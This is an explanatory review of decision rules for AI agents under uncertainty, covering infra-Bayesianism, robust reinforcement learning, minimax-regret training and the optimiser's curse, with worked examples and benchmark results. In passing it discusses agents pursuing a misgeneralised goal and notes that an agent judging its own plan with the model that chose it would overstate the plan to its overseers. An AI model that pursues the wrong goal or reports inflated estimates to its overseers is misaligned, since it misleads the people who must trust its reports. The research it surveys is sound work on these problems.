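A maxmin agent whose hypothesis set covers every way Omega might choose will refuse. An expected-utility maximiser would refuse too if it suspected what Omega was doing, and after losing three bets in four it ought to. It can't come to suspect this if it gave the possibility zero probability at the start. (Either agent could do better by answering with a coin flip that Omega can't predict, which brings back the 5 cents.)

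### Hypotheses with gaps

In 2020, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different kind of hypothesis in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. It specifies the part of the world the agent can predict and leaves the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about a stream of bits might be that every second bit is 0, with no restriction on the others. This can be exactly true even if the other bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model.

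The agent gives these hypotheses ordinary probabilities and learns which of them fit. Within each one it assumes the worst. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and contains the distributions Cᵢ, an action's score is

Σ wᵢ · min over p in Cᵢ of EU(a, p)

Weighting hypotheses helps an agent avoid paralysis. Suppose an agent can install an update to a program or keep the old version. It puts 99% on an ordinary hypothesis, under which updating is worth 0.9 and keeping the old version is worth 0.5. It puts the other 1% on a hypothesis under which anything could happen, so both options have a worst case of 0. The weighted averages are 0.891 and 0.495, and the agent installs the update. The second hypothesis adds 0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher. If the agent had instead taken the worst case over both hypotheses without weighting them, both options would have scored 0 and it would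 have had no basis for choosing.

The weights also remove some of the protection. If, under the 1% hypothesis, only the update could cause a disaster, the agent would still install it, much as an expected-utility maximiser would, because installing scores 0.891 and not installing scores 0.5. So somebody has to decide which doubts get a weight, and Soares thought there was no principled way to do that.

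### Keeping count of what could have happened

An ordinary maxmin agent can abandon a good plan when it learns something, as happened with Ellsberg's urn. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this with an unusual update, which the 2020 introduction motivates with a small game. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent calls "heads" or "tails". The agent can't put odds on which of two sets of payoffs is in force:

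- **COPY** pays 1 for a call that matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- **REVERSE HEADS** pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the call. If it lands heads, calling "tails" pays 1 and calling "heads" pays 0.

Among plans that don't randomise, always calling "tails" is best, with an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Calling whatever the coin shows earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

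Then the coin lands heads. An agent that forgets about the tails branch sees that either call could pay 0, and is indifferent. The infra-Bayesian agent remembers what its plan would have earned, on average, from the branch that didn't happen, and adds that to each environment's score:

| Environment | Carried over from tails | Added by calling "heads" | Added by calling "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
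| COPY | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

Calling "heads" now has a worst total of 0.25 and calling "tails" has a worst total of 0.50, so the agent sticks to its plan.

In general the agent stores each possibility as a pair (m, b). Here m is a probability distribution that may have shrunk so that it sums to less than 1, and b is the amount carried over, called the offset. If the agent observes event L and g is the reward its plan earns, the update is

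(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + expected g under m outside L)

The agent then rescales everything, which doesn't change the ranking of its options. If there is only one pair, this is the same as Bayes' rule.

The offset also solves the urn problem. Suppose an agent with a $100 bet on "black or yellow" learns that the ball isn't yellow. If x was the original chance of black, the offset is 100(2/3 − x) dollars. Staying with black scores 100x plus the offset, for a total of $66.67 whatever x is. Switching to red scores $33.33 plus the offset, for a total that could be as low as $33.33, so the agent stays with black. It also has no reason to pay to avoid news, since it can always plan to ignore the news.

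The drawback, as with Hanany and Klibanoff's method, is that the agent's choice can depend on a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be zero and the agent would prefer red. The agent also has to know what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen, which is easy for a coin flip but hard for a week of work on a company's servers.

### Regret against the worst case

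Consistency is of little use if the agent never learns. The papers since 2024 measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with some standard. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option (an "arm") and sees the resulting reward.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a city's traffic lights as an example. Each day an agent sets how long the lights stay green. The expected number of trips from the residential district is fixed but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema varies with the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. For N days, regret is

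N · (best average reward that anyone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis) − (the agent's expected total reward in the worst case)

Kosoy proved that, for a broad class of such problems, regret over N days grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic between them. It finds the surviving hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the results rule out some hypotheses. This is nearly the opposite of Cohen and Hutter's agent, which plans for the worst model it hasn't ruled out. Optimism is a sensible way to explore traffic light settings, because a bad setting can be changed the next day, but it would be a bad way to explore if one setting could destroy the city. The theorem doesn't cover traps,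 which are mistakes that can't be undone.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the results to tasks with many steps, again with a fresh start after each attempt. Over T attempts, regret grows like √T, compared with T to the power 2/3 in the best earlier result. For a million attempts, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, before constants. The method for a finite list of hypotheses works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray far from it. Another bettor reliably profits if the forecasts are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning forever, so the forecasts can't stay badly wrong or overly optimistic. The algorithm is too slow for practical use.

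Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one, which compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. It is stronger than it looks, though, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If an arm's average reward is at least 0.6, it is also at least 0.3, and an agent with low regret on both hypotheses has to average about 0.6. Unfortunately, Kosoy also found that hypotheses that specify only a minimum average reward, which are the kind a safety engineer would like to write down, often lead to poor regret bounds.

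All of these results still assume realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis is true, although this is much easier to satisfy when hypotheses can have gaps. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) makes the same assumption but studies only prediction, without actions or rewards. The learner predicts a set of outcomes, such as the places a car could be in one second, whatever its driver does. It makes a mistake if the real outcome is missing from the set, or if the set includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypotheses, the number of mistakes in N predictions either has a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N or grows in proportion to N.

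Gaps can make learning much slower. Suppose the outcome is always 1 at one unknown position out of 1,024, and can be 0 or 1 at the others. A learner can make as many as 1,023 mistakes, compared with at most 10 for the same number of ordinary hypotheses that each predict a single outcome. Because a 1 can occur at any position, seeing a 1 doesn't identify the unknown position, and the learner may have to rule out positions one at a time.

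### The trap bandit

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first working implementation, an agent for very small problems, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first tested the agent with a single pair (m, b), and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The main test has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. A safe world has no such losses. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is safe.

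| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here means how far an agent is expected to fall short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world. A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. Bayesian agents that explored more, by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs, did about as badly with the wrong prior, at 64.5%.

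In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and easily beat one with a terrible prior. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. On those assumptions, if r is the probability that the world is risky, the higher-paying arm is worth an average of 0.7 − 10r per pull and the other arm 0.3. A Bayesian that has learned which arm pays more will therefore avoid it whenever r is above 4%. One that started at 50% out of ignorance would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The worst-case rule usefully protects against a prior that badly underestimates the risk, but here a designer could get the same protection from a 5% prior on the world being risky.

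The agent does poorly in the safe worlds, where its regret of 39.6 is the same as from pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It works out which arm is better but avoids it because that is where the trap would be, so it never collects the evidence that there is no trap. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, its regret is linear, so it loses about ten times as much in a run ten times as long.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the problem infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve, where the true world is missing from an agent's hypotheses. Every agent in the experiment includes the true world, even the Bayesian that gives risky worlds only a 1% probability, so the experiment tests only the effect of badly chosen probabilities. A test of missing hypotheses would look more like the doubling coin flips.

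### Refusing the arm that pays more

In another bandit problem from Aryal and colleagues, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, and possibly hostile, picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents that are each certain that both probabilities sit at particular ends of their ranges. Some of these agents choose arm 1 and can end up with an average of 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2, since it would expect an average of 0.6 from arm 2 and 0.5 from arm 1. But they argue that the limits alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

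Their agent would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 paid more round after round. They argue that this is correct because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive, planning to cut its payout as soon as the agent switches.

This argument supports refusing arm 1 on the next pull much better than it supports refusing it for the next 10,000. If arm 1 keeps paying 0.7 while arm 2 pays 0.4, the agent gives up 3,000. Older algorithms for adversarial bandits assume nothing about how the payoffs arise and still come close to the best single arm. As Kosoy notes, their regret grows like the square root of the number of arms times the number of rounds, which is about 141 here, up to a constant. An agent using one of them would try arm 1, keep it while it paid, and lose comparatively little if it turned out to be bait. Refusing makes more sense when a single bad pull is intolerable, as in the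 trap bandit, but here the worst a pull can do is pay nothing.

Infra-Bayesianism does not require the refusal either. This agent has only one hypothesis, the full range of probabilities for both arms, so it has nothing to learn. It has no regret by the standard in Kosoy's theorems, because no policy could guarantee more than 0.4 under that hypothesis. If the agent also had a second hypothesis, that arm 1's probability of paying is always at least 0.6, it would have to find out whether that hypothesis was true in order to have low regret on both.

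## Robust reinforcement learning in theory and in tests

Researchers have so far tested infra-Bayesian agents only on very small problems. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning, who train robots in simulators, have tried worst-case rules on larger ones, because a policy that works in a simulator often fails on a real robot when the floor is more slippery or the motors respond late. The mathematics of planning explains why worst-case agents are often more cautious than their designers intended, and the tests give some evidence about whether the caution helps.

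### Planning one step at a time

Most of this work uses Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy's return is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

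The value of a state, V(s), is the highest return the agent can expect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Once the agent knows what each next state is worth, it only has to compare its immediate actions, so a long plan becomes a series of one-step choices.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel over two bridges in a row. A delivery is worth 1, a fall is worth 0, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting. If each bridge holds with probability 0.99, standing between them is worth 0.99, and standing at the start is worth 0.99 · 0.99, or about 0.98. A detour succeeds with probability 0.7, so the robot takes the bridges.

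Real robots rarely know the transition probabilities exactly. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a hypothesis set C of transition models and looks for the policy π with the best return R under the worst of them:

max over π of min over P in C of R(π, P)

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard way to solve such problems, which uses a robust Bellman equation:

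V(s) = max over a of min over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here C(s, a) contains every next-state distribution that the agent considers possible after action a in state s. The equation applies maxmin expected utility at every step. If the true model is in the set, the agent can expect a return of at least V(s).

### Two weak bridges

Now suppose each bridge holds with probability 0.99 or 0.80, and the designer knows that at most one is weak. In the worst case, one is weak and the robot gets across with probability 0.80 · 0.99 = 0.792, which is better than the detour.

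Under the robust Bellman equation, the robot takes the detour instead. Between the bridges, the worst case is that the second one is weak, so that position is worth 0.80. At the start, the worst case is that the first one is weak, so the bridges are worth 0.80 · 0.80 = 0.64. Taking the detour lowers the robot's chance of delivering the parcel by at least 9 percentage points.

The calculation treats both bridges as weak, which the designer knows can't happen. It is correct only for a rectangular set, one in which an adversary can pick the worst model separately in every state. (Economists use rectangular sets to keep an ambiguity-averse agent's later choices consistent with its plans.) The error grows with the number of bridges. With ten bridges, at most one of them weak, the true worst case is a 73% chance of success, but the rectangular calculation gives 11%.

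Designers accept this because the exact problem is NP-hard for general hypothesis sets, as Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) note in *ADARL*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. If a network has 100 bridges and up to five could be weak, there are more than 79 million possible models. A rectangular planner solves one small problem for each bridge instead of examining whole models.

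The shortcut also stops the robot from using what it learns. If a sensor shows that the first bridge is weak, the second must be strong, and the robot should expect a 99% chance of crossing it. A rectangular planner still assumes an 80% chance, so it would take a second detour with a 90% chance of success.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sets that are rectangular by state and action from sets that meet a milder condition, being rectangular only by state. Hedging with Raiffa's coin can help under the milder condition but not under the stricter one. Suppose a server has one of two faults, and an agent can install one of two patches, one for each fault. If the set is rectangular by state and action, the adversary can make both patches fail, so both score 0. If it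 is rectangular only by state, the adversary has to pick one fault, and an agent that chooses its patch with a coin flip repairs the server half the time.

Other uncertainty sets limit how many things can go wrong. Grand-Clément covers one such family, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which describes the bridges well. Ma and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Shie Mannor and colleagues with using linked uncertainties of this kind to avoid excessive caution.

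Even within a single state, the designer has to decide which distributions belong in the set. The usual choice is a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the best estimate. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a ball gives the designer little control over which models count as plausible. Suppose a robot's best estimate is that it has a 90% chance of crossing a bridge, a 9% chance of getting stuck and a 1% chance of falling. A ball that lets the adversary move 5 percentage points of probability includes a 6% chance of falling, even if a guard rail makes falling almost impossible, but excludes a 19% chance of getting stuck, even if rain raises the chance to that level.

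### When extreme pessimism did harm

An older line of work used maximin, which looks only at the worst outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learning rule for it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth. After taking action a, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

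The estimate can fall but never rise, so one piece of bad luck lowers it permanently.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a good example from Heger in favour of the worst-case rule. Leaving out a small amount common to both, one policy returns 311 on average but can return as little as 44, while the other always returns 310. Giving up one point of average return to remove that risk seems worthwhile.

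The results were worse in a test by Chris Gaskett in 2003, which García and Fernández describe. Gaskett's simulated agent moved around near a cliff, and its actions had partly random results. Under Heger's rule, the agent was so pessimistic that the rule could do more harm than good. Gaskett then tried a compromise that values the next state at

(1 − β) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

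With β = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, but it sometimes reached its goal, which it had not done under Heger's rule.

A β of 0.5 is still too cautious. Suppose that in a cell beside the cliff, the best action is worth 10 and stepping off the edge is worth −100. The agent would never choose to step off, but the formula gives that action half the weight, so the cell's value is −45. For any β above about 0.09, the value is negative, and the agent would rather avoid the cell even if the only path to its goal runs through it.

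Gaskett's test is evidence against maximin, but not against every worst-case rule. For example, a robust planner with a narrow hypothesis set would take the probability of a fall into account. Heger also proposed a softer criterion that ignores returns below a cutoff if they are rare enough.

García and Fernández also cite 2012 work that found an equivalence between robust planning and exponential utility in Markov decision processes. This resembles the equivalence between multiplier preferences and constant absolute risk aversion for a single choice.

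### Training against an adversary

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires searching for the worst model at every state, which is impractical for a robot with dozens of joints. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues replaced this search with a second learner, called an adversary. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the adversary learns to push the simulated robot with forces of limited strength, while the robot learns to do its task despite the pushes. The robot therefore gets most of its practice in the situations it currently handles worst.

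The limit on the adversary's force serves as the hypothesis set. An adversary that can push at full strength on every step is like a rectangular set, because each push is independent of the others. An adversary with a fixed budget of force for the whole trip would be less extreme. Training against a learned adversary lacks the guarantee that comes with exact planning, because the adversary can miss the push that would do the most damage.

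A simpler method, domain randomisation, has no adversary. The trainers vary friction, weight and other properties at random, and the robot learns whatever works best on average. This makes it an expected-utility maximiser whose prior is the distribution the trainers sample from. If they drew the three possible pairs of bridges equally often, crossing would succeed about 85% of the time, so the robot would learn to take the bridges.

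Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, prefer an average of this kind because worst-case analysis treats the environment as an opponent. Li and colleagues also sample models from a ball instead of searching for the worst one. In simulated control tasks, their agents scored higher than agents trained with existing robust methods. But their method also adjusted the policy's complexity during training, so the result doesn't show that sampling alone is better than planning for the worst case.

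### A test of 20 algorithms

These methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test their own method on the kind of disturbance it was built for. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues put 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones through the same tests of walking, handling objects, navigation and driving. They trained each algorithm on the normal version of a task using its own usual procedure, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 settings that disturbed the robot's physics, sensors or commands, delayed its signals, or changed the scene. They used five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition, and scored performance from fixed reference returns set at 0 and 100 for each task.

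The robust algorithms scored higher on average at all four levels of severity. Their lead was 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, so some of the narrowing is to be expected. It also fits the theory, since planning for a hypothesis set provides no guarantee when the actual environment is outside that set.

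The average says little about worst-case rules in particular, because many of the algorithms labelled robust don't use one:

| Method | What happens in training | Does it plan for a worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | The agent estimates values with the worst transition model in a set | Yes |
| RARL (Pinto's method) | A learned adversary pushes the robot | Approximately |
| ATLA-SA | A learned adversary distorts what the agent observes, and a penalty steadies its decisions | Approximately, for observations |
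| RORL | The agent smooths its decisions over similar observations and uses pessimistic value estimates | Partly |
| FWM | A learned model generates possible futures to train on | No |
| Domain randomisation | The simulator draws physical properties at random | No |

A narrower test used 44 settings, each of which disturbed one thing. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, a version of domain randomisation, which is an averaging method, did best when the physics changed or signals arrived late. Robust planning has the most theory behind it in that category. ATLA-SA, which uses an adversary, did best when the agent's observations or actions were disturbed.

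ATLA-SA targets disturbances to observations, and domain randomisation targets disturbances to physics. Each did well on its own target and also on something it wasn't designed for. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the best method varied by disturbance, and most did little better than the standard algorithm they were built on. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict its strengths. They add that some of the differences come from the underlying learning algorithm rather than the changes made for robustness.

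The scoring also favours averaging methods. Chen and colleagues average each algorithm's score over the disturbances, as an expected-utility maximiser would. A method designed for the worst case could have the best worst-case score and still have a mediocre average.

The most worrying results came from combined disturbances. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method of each kind, ATLA-SA and RORL, on a one-legged hopping robot and an arm that pushes objects. When they changed the hopper's physics, motors, outside forces and timing together, both methods fell below half their normal scores and did worse than under any of those changes alone. These agents had prepared for one kind of disturbance and faced several, so they were not cautious enough, unlike a rectangular planner, which is too cautious about the bridges because it assumes everything can go wrong at once.

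A further test supports the complaint about ball-shaped sets. Chen and colleagues disturbed a robot while it put a battery into a computer mouse. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, controlled the robot. The robot kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a change in brightness about seven times as large barely reduced performance. A designer who drew a ball around the normal images would have to include very large changes in brightness to cover a small amount of blur that severely reduces performance.

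A policy can also score well on a task while behaving dangerously. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation and another called SPiDR both reached 99.6% on the task. SPiDR, which adds a penalty when its models disagree about safety, kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while the other policy exceeded the limit in every episode. An agent that can trade safety for reward may need a separate limit on harm, whatever rule it uses to handle uncertainty.

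Such limits are harder to enforce in the worst case. A common approach replaces the limit with a penalty for violating it and adjusts the size of the penalty until the agent stays within the limit. Ma and colleagues proved that the mathematical property that usually justifies this approach can fail when both the reward and the limit are evaluated under the worst model. They propose an algorithm that handles the limit directly.

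### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

Robustness usually means that an agent stays competent when conditions change. Such an agent can still pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of 95% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner scores 0.95 on average. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible average could produce this mouse, which would ignore cheese placed anywhere else.

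An adversary that chooses the training mazes could expose the mistake, but a great deal depends on whether it tries to minimise the mouse's score or to maximise its regret. For the mouse that always runs to the corner, the possible mazes look like this:

| Maze | Best possible score | Mouse's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese somewhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
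| Cheese behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the mouse's score can pick either of the last two mazes, since the mouse scores equally badly in both. If the mouse learns to find cheese that has moved, the adversary can always switch to the maze with the walled-off cheese, where no mouse can score anything and there is nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises regret avoids that maze because regret there is zero. It picks the one where the cheese has moved, and keeps picking such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

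Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each kind of training, where ε is how far training stops short of a perfect solution. In ordinary training, if the share of mazes that reveal the wrong goal is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal wherever the two goals conflict. Ordinary training can therefore go wrong, though the result doesn't show that it will. Under minimax regret, every policy within ε of the best solution is also within ε of the best possible return for any mixture of mazes. This is because the mouse sees which maze it is in, so a perfect mouse would have zero regret in every maze. A mouse within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of them.

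They tested this in three kinds of maze: the one with the corner, one where the cheese usually sat on a dish, and one where the mouse needed keys to open chests. Keys were normally scarce in the last maze, so a mouse could learn to value them for their own sake and keep collecting them after it had enough.

With ordinary random training, the mouse learned the right goal only when about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the wrong one, or about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some with less. The most advanced method stores mazes with high regret and makes edited copies of them. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each maze, it was robust in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

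In practice, it is usually impossible to compute the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating regret by subtracting the agent's current average score in a maze from the highest score it had ever achieved there. This works badly when the agent has never done well. If a mouse has never opened many chests in a maze full of keys, its estimated regret there is low, and the adversary chooses other mazes. With this estimate, the same advanced method did worse than random training in the maze with the keys.

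The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run in the two cheese mazes. Using the extra time for ordinary training didn't make up the difference. In the maze with the dish, 1.5 billion steps of random training still gave less protection against the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

Training against the lowest score failed, as expected from the table. In most runs in the corner maze, the adversary filled about 80% of its stock with impossible mazes, whereas only about 18% of ordinary mazes are impossible. The mice did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place. This is the paralysis problem again, caused here by an adversary that can make every task impossible.

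With minimax regret, designers don't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn, but they do need a way to produce situations that reveal the mistake. When none of the training mazes revealed it, the regret-based methods succeeded only if their edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The reward also has to be right in those situations. An adversary that searches for high regret will often choose unusual cases, where a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong, and the agent will learn those errors thoroughly.

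This kind of training doesn't make an agent cautious, either. The strong guarantee applies to an agent that can tell which situation it is in, but an agent that has written an untested software change can't tell whether the change is safe. With nobody to ask, an agent following minimax regret would run the change anyway, as in the first section.

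## Pessimism about data and rewards

The agents in the previous section practised in simulators, where a fall does no damage. Other agents have to learn from a fixed record of what someone else did, or pursue a reward that only approximates what people want. In both cases, the agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, which is often one it has overestimated.

### The optimiser's curse

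*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Suppose you compare three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option you choose will disappoint you by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2 (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). A stronger optimiser compares more options, so errors of the same size lead it to overestimate its choice by more.

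The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the three values are 1 apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and you pick the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the disappointment is only 0.07. The original paper gave too low a figure, 0.22, for values that are 1 apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation.

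*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for software that picks whichever decision did best on past data, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin looked at 55 papers that learned a policy from data and reported its benefits. All but two used a method that has this bias. Accurate models, randomised data and splitting the sample don't remove it, even in combination. An AI agent would mislead its overseers in the same way if it chose a plan with a model and then used the same model to tell them how well the plan would work.

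Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values vary around m with variance τ², and an estimate V has an error with variance σ², the adjusted value (for normal distributions) is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (V − m)

The noisier the estimate, the closer this moves it to m.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated the effect with boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on nine other boxes are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins. If you expected a box to hold about 45 coins, give or take 5, the formula adjusts the 60 to about 49, so you take the box with 50.

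A worst-case rule also takes that box. The error can't be more than 19, so the box labelled 60 could hold as few as 41 coins. If the accurate label were 46, averaging would pick the noisy box, whose expected count is about 49, while the worst-case rule would pick the box with 46. Averaging is better if the prior is right. The worst-case rule needs no prior, but it needs a limit on the error.

Neither adjustment changes the choice if every option has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, because the adjusted scores stay in the same order. Penalising poorly supported options helps only when some options have better support than others. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating the winner's value differs from the best method for minimising regret.

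### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a dataset of someone else's actions and their results, and can't try anything itself during training. It has to guess the value of actions missing from the data, and some of these guesses will be much too high. The agent prefers the actions it overestimates and uses their inflated values to judge the steps that lead to them, so the error spreads.

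Let M be the set of world models that fit the data, J(π, m) the expected return of policy π in model m, and P(m) the probability of m given the data. The agent can then pursue either of two objectives:

| Approach | Objective |
|---|---|
| Worst case | max over π of min over m in M of J(π, m) |
| Average | max over π of Σ P(m) · J(π, m) |

Most offline methods use some version of the first. A common method trains several models, measures how much their predictions about an action differ, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the action's reward. This is roughly what an agent with multiplier preferences would do.

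*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for averaging over plausible models, which is neutral about ambiguity. Its first example is a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. The agent then gets 100 pulls of its own. Its models' predictions differ roughly ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the familiar one, so an agent that penalizes these differences heavily enough never tries the unseen arm. The Bayesian agent tries it for a while and then keeps whichever arm seems better.

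Suppose ten pulls are enough to tell whether the unseen arm is better. If that arm gives a reward 20% of the time, an agent that tries it loses 3 rewards on average. If it gives a reward 80% of the time, the agent gains 30. A minimax-regret agent would also try the arm, because never trying it could mean missing as many as 50 rewards.

This is a good argument for experimenting when a bad pull loses at most 1, but not when an arm might destroy the agent. In that case, as in the trap bandit, an averaging agent's safety depends on how well it estimates the probability of the trap.

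### A contest on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues built the averaging approach into an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It trains 100 world models on the data and trains a policy in simulated runs, each of which uses one model throughout. The policy has a memory, so it can use what it has observed during a task to adapt to the real environment.

Without a penalty, the agent needs some other protection against the optimiser's curse, and NEUBAY uses long imagined runs. It estimates an action's value by adding up the rewards along a run of H steps, then adding γ^H times a guess about everything that follows. That guess is the part most prone to inflation. With γ = 0.99, its weight falls from 0.95 after 5 steps to less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY often plans 64 to 512 steps ahead and ends a run when its models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. When the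 researchers lowered that threshold so that runs ended much earlier, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent's value estimates became far too high. NEUBAY therefore still relies on its models' disagreement, but uses it to decide how far ahead to plan.

They tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots, against many conservative methods:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival with a world model |
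|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand and arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues call this competitive, which seems fair for the first row but generous for the last. NEUBAY achieved the best result so far on 7 datasets, with statistically significant gains on 3 of them.

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the quality of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor data, and on 5 of the 7 that came from mediocre policies but covered a fair range of situations. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 that covered a narrow range. This fits the bandit example. An agent that stays close to the recorded behaviour can't do well if that behaviour is poor.

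In a more direct test of pessimism, the researchers added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the first group of tasks, a mild penalty left the average score almost unchanged, at 80.4, while the strongest cut it to 57.4. In the mazes where NEUBAY had some success, even the mildest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. But on one narrow dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Each task that benefited needed a different strength of penalty.

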